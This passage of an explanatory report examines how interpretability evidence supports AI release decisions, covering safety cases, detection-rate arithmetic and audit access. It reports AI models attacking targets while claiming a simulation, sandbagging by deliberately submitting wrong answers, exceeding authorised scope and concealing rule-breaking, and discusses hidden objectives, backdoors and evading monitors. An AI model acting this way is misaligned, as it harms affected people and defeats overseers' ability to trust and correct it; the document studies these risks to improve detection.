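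Kumari reports that when Anthropic replayed that transcript from partway through, Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. This suggests that the choice was characteristic of Mythos 5 and not a single unlucky sample. But every replay began after the model had already moved toward the attack, so 83% is not the chance that it would attack if given the task from the start.

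*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports AISI's own study, which used simulated copies of the test and questioned the model. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. These actions and statements are strong evidence against an innocent misunderstanding. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in other developers' models, and they recommend that testers treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

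In these investigations, internal evidence has mainly supported conclusions that behavioural experiments had already made likely. Investigators also had an advantage over release assessors because they knew which transcript to examine and which action to explain.

### The August 2026 Risk Report and Claim 3.4

Anthropic combines its evidence about alignment in its Risk Reports, where it argues that the overall danger from its models is acceptably small. The second report, published in August 2026, covers February to July. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report, notes that the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

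In the argument on misalignment, internal evidence falls mainly under Claim 3.4, which concerns the alignment assessment, the tests and analyses meant to reveal whether a model has dangerous tendencies. A finding from activations can strengthen that assessment, for instance by showing that good behaviour doesn't depend on recognising a test. It contributes less to claims about what a model can do or about the safeguards around it.

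In the card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, Anthropic updated its earlier argument instead of writing a new one. According to thezvi, it accepted that the models' greater capabilities had weakened Claims 3.4 and 4.4, and with them Claims 3 and 4. It left Claims 2 and 5 to 8 unchanged. Mythos 5.2's greater ability to act covertly bears on Claim 1, which Anthropic still upholds. The company kept its overall rating because it considered the remaining arguments sufficient to support its conclusion.

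If so, internal evidence can't have been decisive for the release. It is one part of the assessment, and it could be weaker without changing the rating. This protects the argument from mistakes in interpretability, but readers can infer little from the rating about whether the internal findings were reassuring.

thezvi broadly agrees with the conclusion but worries that this way of updating encourages Anthropic to dismiss each change as too small to matter. The concern is reasonable. If each of five releases reduced the strength of a claim by a tenth, the claim would lose about 41% of its strength in total, although no single update would look alarming.

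Anthropic also had an instance of Mythos 5 review a draft of the Risk Report. The model had access to internal messages, documents and code, and spent 24 minutes on the review. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the review called the section candid and largely faithful, but criticised one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also objected that Anthropic had fully redacted one of the incidents most informative about alignment.

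The review's third criticism matters most for the alignment assessment. A mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had leaked into the training data. A model may recognise a test it was trained on, so Anthropic would need to know which tests were affected before it could interpret the results. A model with an obvious conflict of interest wrote the review, which mentions the conflict, but Anthropic published the criticisms and readers can compare them with the report.

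Anthropic found that awareness of a test was linked to a particular choice in 36% of audit transcripts for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. A steering experiment like the one on Sonnet 4.5 could help estimate how much that awareness changed the models' behaviour.

According to Help Net Security, Anthropic drew on interpretability, monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and external testing for the 5.2 models. According to thezvi, the research organisation METR tested an early version that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. Testing a stronger version is a cautious way to establish a capability limit, but differences between versions could make evidence about alignment misleading in either direction.

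### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's published evidence relies more on models' written reasoning. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, studied whether models acted covertly against their instructions. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed statements about being tested from the models' reasoning, and less common when they added such statements, The Decoder reports.

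This experiment follows the same logic as Anthropic's steering but edits text instead of activations. The edited reasoning still consists of ordinary words, so it is less likely to put the network into a state that never occurs in use. But editing text can't remove suspicions that the model never wrote down. The same study also found cases where a model's actions didn't match its reasoning. In one, a model listed all ten correct answers in its reasoning, then submitted only five and deliberately changed two of them to wrong ones.

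In September 2026, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after in-house safety tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. This is the clearest recent case of a developer holding back a model over its alignment, and the reported reason was the model's behaviour. OpenAI may also have examined the model's activations, but it did not need to do so to reach that finding. Seeing a model exceed its authority is enough to justify a delay, so internal evidence is most useful when the observed behaviour looks good.

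Google's best-documented use of internal evidence is a set of probes that check Gemini for requests to help with cyberattacks. These probes are safeguards on a released product, so they affect how safe the model is to deploy, but they do not establish whether the model itself has a hidden flaw. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team commits to working on problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well and to measuring its progress empirically.

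### Anthropic's change of priorities in December 2026

Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team's main goal used to be to understand fully how neural networks work, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how those components interact. Over the previous year, the team had turned to research likely to help safety work immediately or within six to 18 months.

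The team now focuses on detecting misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues basic research, including on how models generalise from their training, and studies their cognition at several levels of abstraction instead of only through small components. The team aims partly to predict how training will affect a future model's alignment, which could let a developer address problems before the release assessment.

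One reason for the change is that written reasoning may become less informative. Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI had found that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If more of the relevant computation does not appear in the text, developers will need monitors that read activations. Lindsey wants the team to evaluate and deploy these monitors as well as improve them.

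The incidents of 2026 are another reason. Lindsey explains that investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which part of its situation led to the decision. The team had put substantial work into assessing the four cybersecurity incidents and the AISI incident. Anthropic also needs to explain such failures to the public, and a list of active features would not be enough.

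The new priorities suit the evidence that Anthropic has used. The company has had some success showing that a test result depends on evaluation awareness and finding transcripts that deserve a closer look. A complete account of a model's components could in principle have supported a claim that the model has no hidden objective. Better monitors and faster investigations would help developers catch a model misbehaving, but they can't replace such an account.

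## How much weight internal evidence can carry in a case for release

Anthropic could accept a weaker alignment assessment for Mythos 5.2 and still keep its overall risk rating, because other parts of its argument supported the same conclusion. How much an internal finding matters depends on its role in such an argument and on how often the method behind it misses problems or raises false alarms.

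### The safety case

A safety case is an argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting, so the same model can need several cases. Showing that a model is safe enough for a trial by 50 employees in a sealed environment does little to show that it is safe enough for a public release with internet access.

Safety-critical industries have long relied on safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) draws on that tradition to criticise the safety cases that alignment researchers have proposed, using deceptive alignment as a case study. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to the most advanced AI models, whose developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

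Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, describe four kinds of argument a developer could make:

- the model is unable to cause a catastrophe
- control measures would prevent one
- the model is trustworthy even though it could do harm
- credible AI advisers judge the system to be safe, which might become relevant if AI grows much more powerful

Internal evidence is most useful for arguing that a model is trustworthy, because that argument requires the developer to claim that the model has no hidden objective. It can also support arguments from inability and control. A claim of inability is wrong if the model underperformed on purpose in tests, and steering or probes might reveal that. A monitor that reads activations can be one of the control measures.

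Real cases are long and combine many partial arguments. In 2025, Anthropic released a pilot affirmative case about misalignment risks from its models at the time. According to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025), the work on Claude Opus 4 took six months, drew on information from hundreds of people and produced a 60-page report covering nine pathways to catastrophic harm. Bowman found that the usual division into capability, alignment and control did not work well for current models, which could already do "a lot of quite scary things" without monitoring.

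### Finding, explaining and ruling out

The standard for internal evidence is lowest when it is used to find a problem. Once Anthropic's auditing agent had confirmed in conversation that a model recommended bottled water too often, that finding no longer depended on the internal readings being right. Misleading readings would only have wasted some of the agent's time.

Explaining a test result requires stronger evidence. If Anthropic had wrongly explained Claude Sonnet 4.5's good scores, it could have trusted tests it should have discarded, or the reverse. An explanation therefore needs to be tested by an intervention with suitable controls.

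An absence claim is harder still to support because there is no finding to follow up. The developer has only a search that found nothing, and the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the search was to detect what it was looking for if it was there.

### Anthropic's 2024 sketch

In 2024, Anthropic published sketches of three safety cases for a future model that might be able both to cause a catastrophe and to undermine the tests meant to prevent it. One sketch relies mainly on interpretability, but its evidence is hypothetical. Anthropic imagined that the experiments had gone well and considered what the results would support.

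The hypothetical developer has to rule out three kinds of sabotage. The model might work against the company over many separate interactions, hide its behaviour until deployment, or undermine oversight when the developer uses it as a monitor.

1. Train sparse autoencoders on every layer and list concepts related to sabotage, such as secret agendas.
2. Find features for these concepts, using labels from a weaker model and experiments in which researchers instruct or steer the model to misbehave.
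3. Sort the features into those of moderate concern, such as deception, and those of high concern, such as an intention to carry out a harmful plan.
4. Monitor the features while the model is in use. A feature of high concern ends the session, and if this happens more than a handful of times, the developer goes back to a weaker model.

To deal with evaluation awareness, the developer runs each important test in two versions. One prompt tells the model that it is being tested, and the other tells it that it is talking to a real person and nobody is monitoring. In each version, researchers steer features related to truth so that the model treats what the prompt tells it as true. If the model behaves equally well in both, its good behaviour probably doesn't depend on believing that it is being tested.

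The developer also promises never to train the model on these features. If training penalised a deception feature, the model might learn to deceive without activating it. Because the developer does not train on the features, Anthropic calls the monitoring an "independent check" on the rest of the alignment work.

The procedure then has to succeed on three models with planted misalignment. Some features of concern must be active during every harmful act and inactive in harmless situations, and switching them off must prevent the harm. Even complete success on three models would leave a lot of doubt, because a method that catches only 37% of such models would catch all three about 5% of the time. Anthropic adds a game in which a red team tries to build a misaligned model that escapes detection, knowing the procedure but not the features.

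Anthropic concluded that none of its sketches fully dealt with the risk of sabotage. A feature for harmful intentions might be active whenever the model writes about Voldemort. Steering a model to believe it is unmonitored could produce activations so unusual that the model detects something is wrong.

The hardest problem is that a sparse autoencoder may miss features. Anthropic suggested measuring how many training examples a model needs to learn a backdoor and how many an autoencoder needs to learn a feature, then training the autoencoder on enough of the model's data to learn any such backdoor. But if the model learned a backdoor from 500 examples and the autoencoder needed 5,000, even the full training data would contain too few. The experiments in which autoencoders recovered almost no rare features suggest this is a serious possibility.

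### OpenAI's 2026 guidelines

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". It doubts that they can easily be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because models behave in new and complex ways at each level of capability.

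The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines for alignment training, containment and monitoring during reinforcement learning, but not in deployment. Under these guidelines, developers should track whether models recognise tests, and should set thresholds that would block a run. They should also hide a model's written reasoning from automated graders, so that training doesn't teach the model to evade monitors that read that reasoning. Anthropic's sketch keeps features out of training for much the same reason.

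卜 describes in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* how OpenAI wants its staff to review these documents. Another employee writes a dissenting report, looking for weaknesses in the case and giving a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team has to respond. Each senior reviewer can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody responds in time to a high-priority alert.

Neither account mentions interpretability, which is at the centre of Anthropic's sketch. By November, OpenAI had introduced a safety case process, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Models need a safety review before they move from research to internal use and another before external release. OpenAI also uses several layers of protection so that it doesn't depend on any single safeguard. An interpretability method could become another layer. Its failure would then do less damage than in Anthropic's sketch,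 where much of the argument depends on the features.

### Five criteria for a mechanistic claim

Before a reviewer can give weight to a mechanistic finding, someone has to establish how good it is. Barez and colleagues propose five criteria. Most of their measures start from the effect of an intervention. For a set of components $S$ and a prompt $x$, the effect is

$$s(S,x) = M(x) - M(x_{S \leftarrow \tilde{h}})$$

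where $M$ is a score for the behaviour and $x_{S \leftarrow \tilde{h}}$ means that researchers replace the activations of $S$ with reference values while the model processes $x$. Take the claim that a certain group of components makes a model refuse dangerous requests, with the refusal rate as the score.

**Attribution faithfulness** is how well the importance a method assigns to components matches the effect of intervening on them. The measure is the correlation across prompts between the method's score $a(S,x)$ and the intervention's effect $s(S,x)$. Ameisen and colleagues tested something close to this when they compared their graphs' predictions with the results of ablations.

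**Completeness** is how much of the behaviour the components account for. For methods that rebuild activations, such as sparse autoencoders, one measure is the share of the model's performance that survives when researchers use the rebuilt activations:

$$\frac{L_{\text{rebuilt}} - L_{\text{ablated}}}{L_{\text{original}} - L_{\text{ablated}}}$$

Here $L$ is the model's prediction loss, which is lower for better predictions. If the loss is 2.0 normally, 6.0 with the activations ablated and 2.4 with the rebuilt activations, the score is 0.9. Barez and colleagues also suggest counting the share of prompts on which the components have a meaningful effect, since an explanation may work well on some refusals and not at all on others.

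**Stability** means that a finding survives changes that shouldn't affect it, such as a new random seed, reworded prompts or a slightly different setting. The measure of variation across settings is the gap between the highest and lowest results divided by their average. If ablating the components lowers the refusal rate by 30, 20 or 10 points depending on the setting, the variation is $(30-10)/20 = 1$, which means the gap is as large as the average effect.

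**Causal validity** has three parts. Necessity is the share of the behaviour that disappears when researchers ablate the components, and sufficiency is the share that remains when they ablate everything else. Specificity compares the effect on this behaviour with the effects on others:

$$\text{specificity} = \frac{\lvert s(S,B) \rvert}{\sum_{B'} \lvert s(S,B') \rvert}$$

with $s(S,B)$ as the average effect on behaviour $B$, and a sum that runs over $B$ and the control behaviours. If ablation cuts refusals from 90% to 18%, necessity is 0.8. If the model still refuses 63% of the time with only these components intact, sufficiency is 0.7. If the same ablation moves two control behaviours by 12 and 6 points, specificity is 72/90, or 0.8. Researchers should compare necessity and sufficiency with the results for random groups of components of the same size.

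**Human interpretability** is whether an explanation helps people. One measure is how much it improves their predictions of what the model will do on new prompts. If people are right 60% of the time without the explanation and 75% with it, the improvement is 15 percentage points. The language models that Anthropic used as predictors gained nothing from internal tools, which suggests that plausible explanations can fail this test.

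The criteria would make it harder for a developer to report only its most favourable result. But Barez and colleagues set no pass marks, and they accept that any thresholds will need calibrating and that a full evaluation takes substantial resources. They also report that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and that it typically explains 60% to 80% of the variation in a behaviour.

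The criteria are much less useful for claims that a behaviour is absent. Almost every measure requires prompts that bring out the behaviour, and nobody has such prompts for a hidden objective that has never been observed. A method could score well on refusal by all five criteria and still be bad at finding hidden objectives.

### The argument from a clean search

The argument that a model has no hidden objective because a search found none has four premises.

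1. A hidden objective would leave a trace in the model's internal computation.
2. The method would show that trace if it examined the right part of the computation.
3. The method did examine that part.
4. The researchers saw nothing.

The claim that harmful behavior leaves a trace inside the model is the easiest to defend. Anything that changes what a model does must be somewhere in its weights and must affect the activations when it acts. But a backdoor may have no distinctive effect on activations until its trigger appears. The trace may also look harmless because, as Anthropic notes, a feature may be harmful only as part of a particular circuit. For example, features for planning, for a company's servers and for staying quiet could each be harmless but form a harmful circuit together.

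Testing is needed to find out whether the method would show the trace. A feature can have the wrong label, or a more specific feature can activate in its place on some inputs. Anthropic also worries that representations may change over a long context, so that a detector validated on short prompts fails after hours of autonomous work. The best available test, though imperfect, is to try the method on models with planted defects.

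The argument fails at its premise about coverage because some of the model's computation remains unexplained. A search covers only certain layers, prompts and checkpoints, and within these, only what the method can represent. What the method cannot represent ends up in the error nodes of an attribution graph or in the part of an activation that an autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Researchers cannot infer what this remainder contains from a clean search of the features.

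An autoencoder can have a high completeness score and still miss a hidden objective. An objective that is active on one token in 10,000, and causes half of the variation in the activations there, would contribute about 0.005% of the total variation. An autoencoder that explains 95% of the total leaves 5% unexplained, which is 1,000 times the objective's contribution. One that explains 99% still leaves 200 times that contribution unexplained. A disproportionate share of the objective's contribution is also likely to be in the unexplained part, because autoencoders are worst at learning whatever is rare.

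A developer can test part of the remainder by running the model on rebuilt activations alone. If the model behaves the same on an important test, it doesn't need the unexplained part for that behaviour. But this gives no assurance about a trigger that the test doesn't contain. To remove the unexplained part from real use, the developer would have to serve the model in this rebuilt form, which would be less capable.

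Even a report that a search found nothing involves judgement. Features for concealment were active in Claude Mythos Preview while it broke rules, but Anthropic's specialists found no coherent misaligned goal. They may have been right. But researchers should decide which readings count as a detection before they look, because otherwise they can explain away every worrying reading and report a clean search.

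The first three premises together determine the detection rate. If a hidden objective leaves a recognisable trace 80% of the time, the search covers the relevant computation in 75% of those cases, and the method shows the trace in half of the cases it covers, the detection rate is

$$0.8 \times 0.75 \times 0.5 = 0.30$$

For a detection rate of 75%, each of these steps would have to succeed about 91% of the time.

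### What a result should do to confidence

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 models, 100 have a hidden objective. A method that detects 75% of hidden objectives and wrongly flags 10% of clean models would flag 75 of those 100 models and 90 of the 900 clean ones. Hidden objectives would then be present in 25 of the 835 unflagged models (3.0%) and 75 of the 165 flagged models (45%).

In general, if the prior probability of a hidden objective is $\pi$, the detection rate is $d$ and the false-alarm rate is $f$, the probability after a clean result is

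$$\frac{\pi(1-d)}{\pi(1-d) + (1-\pi)(1-f)}$$

If the method detects only 30% of hidden objectives, it misses 70 of the 100 bad models. Those 70 make up 8.0% of the 880 unflagged models, so a clean result lowers the probability that a model is bad only slightly from the original 10%.

| Prior probability | Clean result, 75% detection | Positive result, 75% detection | Clean result, 30% detection | Positive result, 30% detection |
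|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 7.0% | 0.8% | 2.9% |
| 10% | 3.0% | 45% | 8.0% | 25% |
| 30% | 10.6% | 76% | 25% | 56% |

Nobody knows the right prior, because nobody knows how many production models have hidden objectives. Two reviewers with priors of 1% and 30% will still disagree after seeing the same clean result. They can at least use the calculation to see whether their disagreement is about the method or about their priors.

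The false-alarm rate matters more for positive results. If the method with 75% detection flagged half of all clean models, a positive result would raise the probability of a defect from 10% to only 14%. A developer who had tested the method only on models with planted defects wouldn't know its false-alarm rate, and so couldn't say how much a positive result should raise the probability.

At 45%, the model is still slightly more likely to be clean than not, but few people would want to release it without further work. A positive internal result is therefore a good reason to delay the release and look for confirmation, perhaps with new prompts or a steering experiment. If a method detects the problem 30% of the time, a clean result from it is hardly any reason to raise the deployment level.

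### Methods that miss the same things

A developer might hope to make up for a weak method by adding another. If two methods each detect 75% of hidden objectives and raise false alarms on 10% of clean models, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss a hidden objective 6.25% of the time ($0.25^2$). With the 10% prior, two clean results leave a 0.85% probability that the model has a hidden objective.

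But if the second method catches only 20% of the objectives that the first one misses, both miss an objective 20% of the time. If their false alarms are still unrelated, two clean results leave a 2.7% chance that the model has such an objective, barely below the 3.0% after one. If both methods always make the same mistakes, the second adds no evidence.

Internal methods can share blind spots in many ways. If a team searches an autoencoder's features and then builds attribution graphs with a transcoder trained on the same text, a concept that is rare in that text may be missing from both dictionaries. A probe and a steering direction made from the same pairs of prompts will reflect the same narrow idea of deception. Even two unrelated methods will miss a behaviour if researchers use both on the same 50 prompts and none of them triggers it.

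Combining methods works better when they fail for different reasons, as Anthropic's probe and classifier for weapons requests seem to. For hidden objectives, a developer could run two methods on the same set of models with planted defects and report how many each missed and how many both missed. Without the last number, a reader can't tell how much the second method adds.

The same concern applies to internal and behavioural evidence. If recognising a test suppresses both a model's bad behaviour and the internal signs of it, a clean transcript and a clean internal reading have the same cause. A steering experiment that reduces this recognition is more useful because it changes the condition that might have produced both results.

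### Disagreement about the goal

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has expressed the most ambitious hopes for internal evidence in release decisions. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he set the goal of a "brain scan" that would have a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. He compared relying on behaviour to detect deceit with asking someone whether they are a terrorist, which may tell you something but is obviously unreliable. Anthropic aimed to have interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and Amodei bet strongly on a sophisticated and reliable scan within five to ten years.

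A scan can only provide an independent check if the developer is careful about how it uses the results. Amodei imagines using scans as a doctor would, to check the model before and after treatment. This is sensible if the treatment works. But suppose a developer scans a model up to four times, retraining it after each failed scan, and the retraining never removes a hidden objective. If each scan has a 75% chance of detecting the objective and the scans fail independently, a model with a hidden objective will pass at some point 68% of the time ($1 - 0.75^4$). Almost every model without one will also pass. With a 10% prior, the eventual clean scan leaves a 7.1% probability of a hidden objective, compared with 3.0% after a single clean scan. The developer should therefore report every scan, including those that led to retraining.

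Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argued in 2025 that interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI, because current methods make too many errors and researchers can't show that they have missed nothing. He still thinks it is useful as one safeguard among several, because behavioural methods aren't reliable either. His assessment seems right for present methods. How much interpretability adds depends on whether it catches problems that the other safeguards miss, which developers rarely measure.

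His team's pragmatic approach follows from this view. Researchers choose a task that stands in for a real safety problem, try simple methods on it and measure whether they help. They don't need to fully understand the network to discover that suppressing evaluation awareness changes a test result. The risk is that a method that works on today's tasks will fail on a later model that is better at concealment, and that nobody will understand the method well enough to predict the failure.

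Leo Gao of OpenAI defends the more ambitious aim of finding circuits that are both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. He regards this as a long-term bet because he thinks deep understanding is more likely to stay valid as models change. Success would address the absence argument's greatest weakness, because little unexplained computation would remain in which an objective could be hidden. Current circuits leave too much unexplained for a developer to count on this for any release now in preparation.

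Researchers could aim for something more modest than full understanding, such as proving that a mechanism behaves in a certain way on every input from a narrow, well-defined set. This may be feasible for two-digit addition or for a model that only fills in a fixed form, but not for a general assistant.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks the ambitious aim is misguided. In a 2025 essay with Laura Hiscott, he argued that large models are complex systems, like the weather or the brain, and that researchers shouldn't expect to reduce them to mechanisms simple enough for a person to follow. He prefers to study how a model represents concepts as a whole and to control it at that level. His objection is strong against any safety case that depends on a complete list of a model's parts, but much weaker against steering experiments, which don't need one.

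All sides have reason to worry that mechanistic evidence will also become fragile assurance, supporting claims that outsiders can't check or that go beyond the evidence. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding as one of the field's risks. They also complain that researchers often publish carefully chosen examples, and that current practice rewards persuasive explanations whether or not they are faithful to the model.

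A developer could truthfully report in a system card that a search of millions of features found no sign of a hidden objective, without saying how often the search detects one that exists. A reader who assumed a 75% detection rate when it was really 30% would underestimate the remaining risk by more than half. The developer could prevent this misunderstanding by also reporting how many planted objectives the same search caught, how many clean models it wrongly flagged, and how much of the computation it left unexplained.

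## Independent checking of internal evidence

If a developer reports how many planted objectives its search caught, readers still have to trust its numbers. Outsiders can test a released model's behaviour by sending it prompts. To check a finding about the model's internals, they need at least its activations, and often its weights, earlier checkpoints or training data. For most leading models, only the developer has these.

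Developers have good reasons to keep a model's weights and technical details private. Anyone with the weights could run the model without its safeguards, and details of the architecture or training would help competitors. Most proposals for outside checking therefore rely on structured access, in which an evaluator gets more access than an ordinary user but works under a contract and often on a secure computer.

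### What each level of access allows

Seth and Sankarapu use a scale of access that they take from work by Stephen Casper and colleagues.

| Level | What an outsider gets | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | Prompts and outputs | Test scores, refusal rates, and any visible behaviour that a mechanistic finding implies |
| Documentation | Also system cards, descriptions of the architecture and summaries of the training data | Whether the developer's argument follows from the evidence it describes |
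| Grey-box | Activations, gradients or internal logs, usually under a confidentiality agreement or in a secure enclave | Probe scores and readouts, plus ablation and steering if the outsider can change activations |
| White-box | Full weights, training data and access to the training process | All of these, and whether a feature recurs in a retrained sparse autoencoder or a model improves suspiciously after fine-tuning |

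The scale has a fifth level for state bodies that inspect models under legal powers, as in China.

Behavioural access is sometimes enough to test part of a mechanistic explanation. For instance, anyone who can send prompts to Claude 3.5 Haiku can check whether the calculations it invents change with the answer the user suggests. But outsiders can't use prompts alone to test a report that a search of the model's features found no hidden objective, because that finding doesn't imply any particular output.

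Access to documentation can vary independently of the other levels of access. A researcher with an open model's weights can run any probe on it but may know nothing about its training data, while an evaluator inside a company may read hundreds of internal documents without examining the model's activations.

### The audit gap

Seth and Sankarapu define the audit gap as the difference between the access a rule requires and the access outsiders have. For each law or guideline $i$, they judge the level of access that its accepted evidence requires, $A_i$. They compare this with $V_i$, the highest level that outside evaluators could routinely get under the voluntary agreements of 2024 and 2025. If $V_i < A_i$, the gap is the interval $[V_i, A_i]$. They rate a gap amber if structured access could close it, and red if closing it would take access that evaluators don't yet have at scale.

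One study rated 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks and found none for which evaluators had enough access to check every claim. Singapore's AI Verify came closest.

The definition doesn't quite match the ratings. California's SB-53 accepts reports that developers write themselves, based on behavioural tests and documentation, so by the definition its gap should be small. Seth and Sankarapu still rate it red, because nobody could use such material to verify that a model has no hidden objective. Here they are comparing the access outsiders have with the access outsiders would need to check that claim. This comparison is more useful for a release decision because it doesn't depend on what evidence a law accepts.

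The ratings also involve judgement, as Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge. When they rated five disputed rows green for the claims that behavioural tests can settle, 17 of the 21 rows still had a gap for at least one kind of claim.

### What the rules require

According to Seth and Sankarapu, no law now in force clearly requires developers to submit mechanistic evidence. They read Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, which covers general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, as accepting behavioural tests and documentation. SB-53 requires developers to report on catastrophic risk and to disclose critical incidents within 15 days, but it does not require an outside audit before launch.

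They rate the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI as assuming only behavioural access. This rating is less dependable because they checked only four of the 21 rows against the original legal texts, and the Code was not one of the four. It doesn't settle what the Code says about evaluators' access to a model's internals.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people overseeing certain systems be able to "correctly interpret" the output, but it does not define how faithful an interpretation must be. Seth and Sankarapu point out that a developer could technically comply by providing a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an input that seem to have most influenced the output. Such a map gives little information about how the model computed its answer.

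SB-1047, a California bill that preceded SB-53, is the only instrument they rate as assuming white-box access. It would have required a third party to judge a model's safety before launch, but the governor vetoed it. SB-53 also addressed catastrophic risk but relied on disclosure.

Seth and Sankarapu recommend that lawmakers say what each kind of evidence can establish, and set different standards for claims that testers can measure and for claims that something is absent. They don't think regulators should demand mechanistic evidence yet.

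### A pilot in six parts

Instead, they propose a six-part voluntary pilot with organisations that already test models before release, such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

1. The developer makes a claim of the form "the model reliably does X in context C", which the verifier can decide using test examples that the verifier controls. For instance, the model might reliably refuse to give detailed help with making biological weapons.
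2. The developer supports the claim with ordinary refusal rates and three lines of internal evidence. A linear probe predicts whether a prompt calls for the behaviour. A patching experiment identifies components whose ablation pushes the refusal rate below a threshold. A before-and-after comparison shows that the probe's direction, or the circuit, emerged during safety training and not earlier.
3. The verifier or another independent body sets minimum standards in advance. The probe needs an AUROC of at least 0.95 on new scenarios involving concealment, the ablation must have an effect of at least 1.5 standard deviations of the refusal rate, and the before-and-after difference must be above zero. The developer and verifier can agree on stricter standards but not on looser ones.
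4. The verifier repeats the analysis in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that keeps the weights and training data inside. The verifier follows the developer's published code and logs any departure from it.
5. The parties fix a compute budget beforehand, for example one day on a single H100 graphics processor. This stops costs from growing and prevents the verifier from trying variations until one fails.
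6. The verifier publishes the result even if the evidence could not be reproduced.

The choice of claim limits what the pilot can achieve. A tester can observe whether a model refuses to help with biological weapons, and Seth and Sankarapu themselves think behavioural tests are enough for claims like that. The pilot seemed necessary because of claims that no set of test examples can settle, such as whether a model has a hidden objective, but as written it excludes them. It could still show whether outsiders can reproduce mechanistic evidence.

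The pilot would be more informative if it mixed clean models with ones that have planted objectives. The verifier could then measure whether the three lines of evidence separate the two groups better than good behavioural tests do. This would directly address the argument of Seth and Sankarapu, who say they would substantially revise their position if such evidence could not distinguish aligned models from sophisticated misaligned ones any better than behavioural tests.

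### How much the minimum standards would prove

Seth and Sankarapu based the AUROC standard on the results of the 2025 deception probe, but a probe of the same design later did little better than chance at detecting sandbagging. A developer could therefore pass or fail mostly because of which scenarios the verifier chooses.

The number of examples matters too. By a standard approximation, an AUROC of 0.96 measured on 50 examples of each kind has a standard error of about 0.02. A probe whose true score is 0.96 would score below the 0.95 standard about 30% of the time. With 1,000 examples of each kind, this would happen about 1% of the time.

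The standard for ablation can be too easy to meet. Suppose a model refuses 90% of dangerous requests on average, and this rate varies between batches of prompts with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. To meet the standard, the ablation must lower the rate by 6 points, to 84%. If the standard deviation is only 1 point, a fall to 88.5% is enough, so a developer could meet the standard with components that contribute very little to refusal. The verifier could avoid this by also requiring a minimum fall in percentage points.

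The before-and-after comparison can fail even when the model refuses dangerous requests reliably. The model may recognise these requests using concepts it learned before safety training, which then connected those concepts to refusal. In that case, the probe's direction would have existed before safety training.

Verifiers who run the developer's code can also reproduce the developer's mistakes. The released code for the 2025 deception probe contained the threshold error that Cooney and colleagues later corrected. A verifier who ran that code in a secure enclave would have got the same inflated detection rate and recorded a successful reproduction. Verifiers should therefore write at least part of the analysis themselves.

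One H100-day is enough for probes and some patching. It would not be enough for new attribution graphs, because training a transcoder even for a model as small as Llama-3.2-1B took more than five H100-days. The verifier would have to rely on the developer's transcoder, despite any features missing from its dictionary.

Model size is a bigger obstacle. Seth and Sankarapu think probes and smaller patching experiments are feasible in secure hardware on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They consider full patching infeasible for now on models with 405 billion or more parameters, because the overhead in current enclaves would be prohibitive. The before-and-after comparison also requires the weights from before safety training, which developers may refuse to provide. A company could run the pilot on a small model and pass, but the result would provide very little evidence about its largest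 production model.

The objection Seth and Sankarapu take most seriously is that the pilot could replace fragile behavioural assurance with fragile mechanistic assurance. A probe can give consistent scores without detecting the property it is supposed to detect. In an earlier paper, *Interpretability as Alignment* (2025), Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu warned that "explanation theater", compelling accounts of a model that fail under scrutiny, could give auditors false confidence. A developer might even train a model to have an easily detected representation of refusal that has little effect on whether it refuses in actual use.

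They reply that three lines of evidence are harder to fake than one, and that agreement between them is more convincing. This is true if the lines can fail separately. But the same narrow set of prompts could mislead all three, and when researchers compare the model with an earlier checkpoint, they may only be looking for the direction the probe already found.

Seth and Sankarapu would like developers to be able, by 2028, to submit a verifier's certificate under Article 55. The certificate would follow a 72-hour audit and give the probe's AUROC, the size of the ablation effect and a hash (a short code that identifies what ran in the enclave). It could help establish that the verifier examined the production model and not an earlier checkpoint, but regulators would have to avoid treating it as proof that the model is safe.

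### Embedded evaluators
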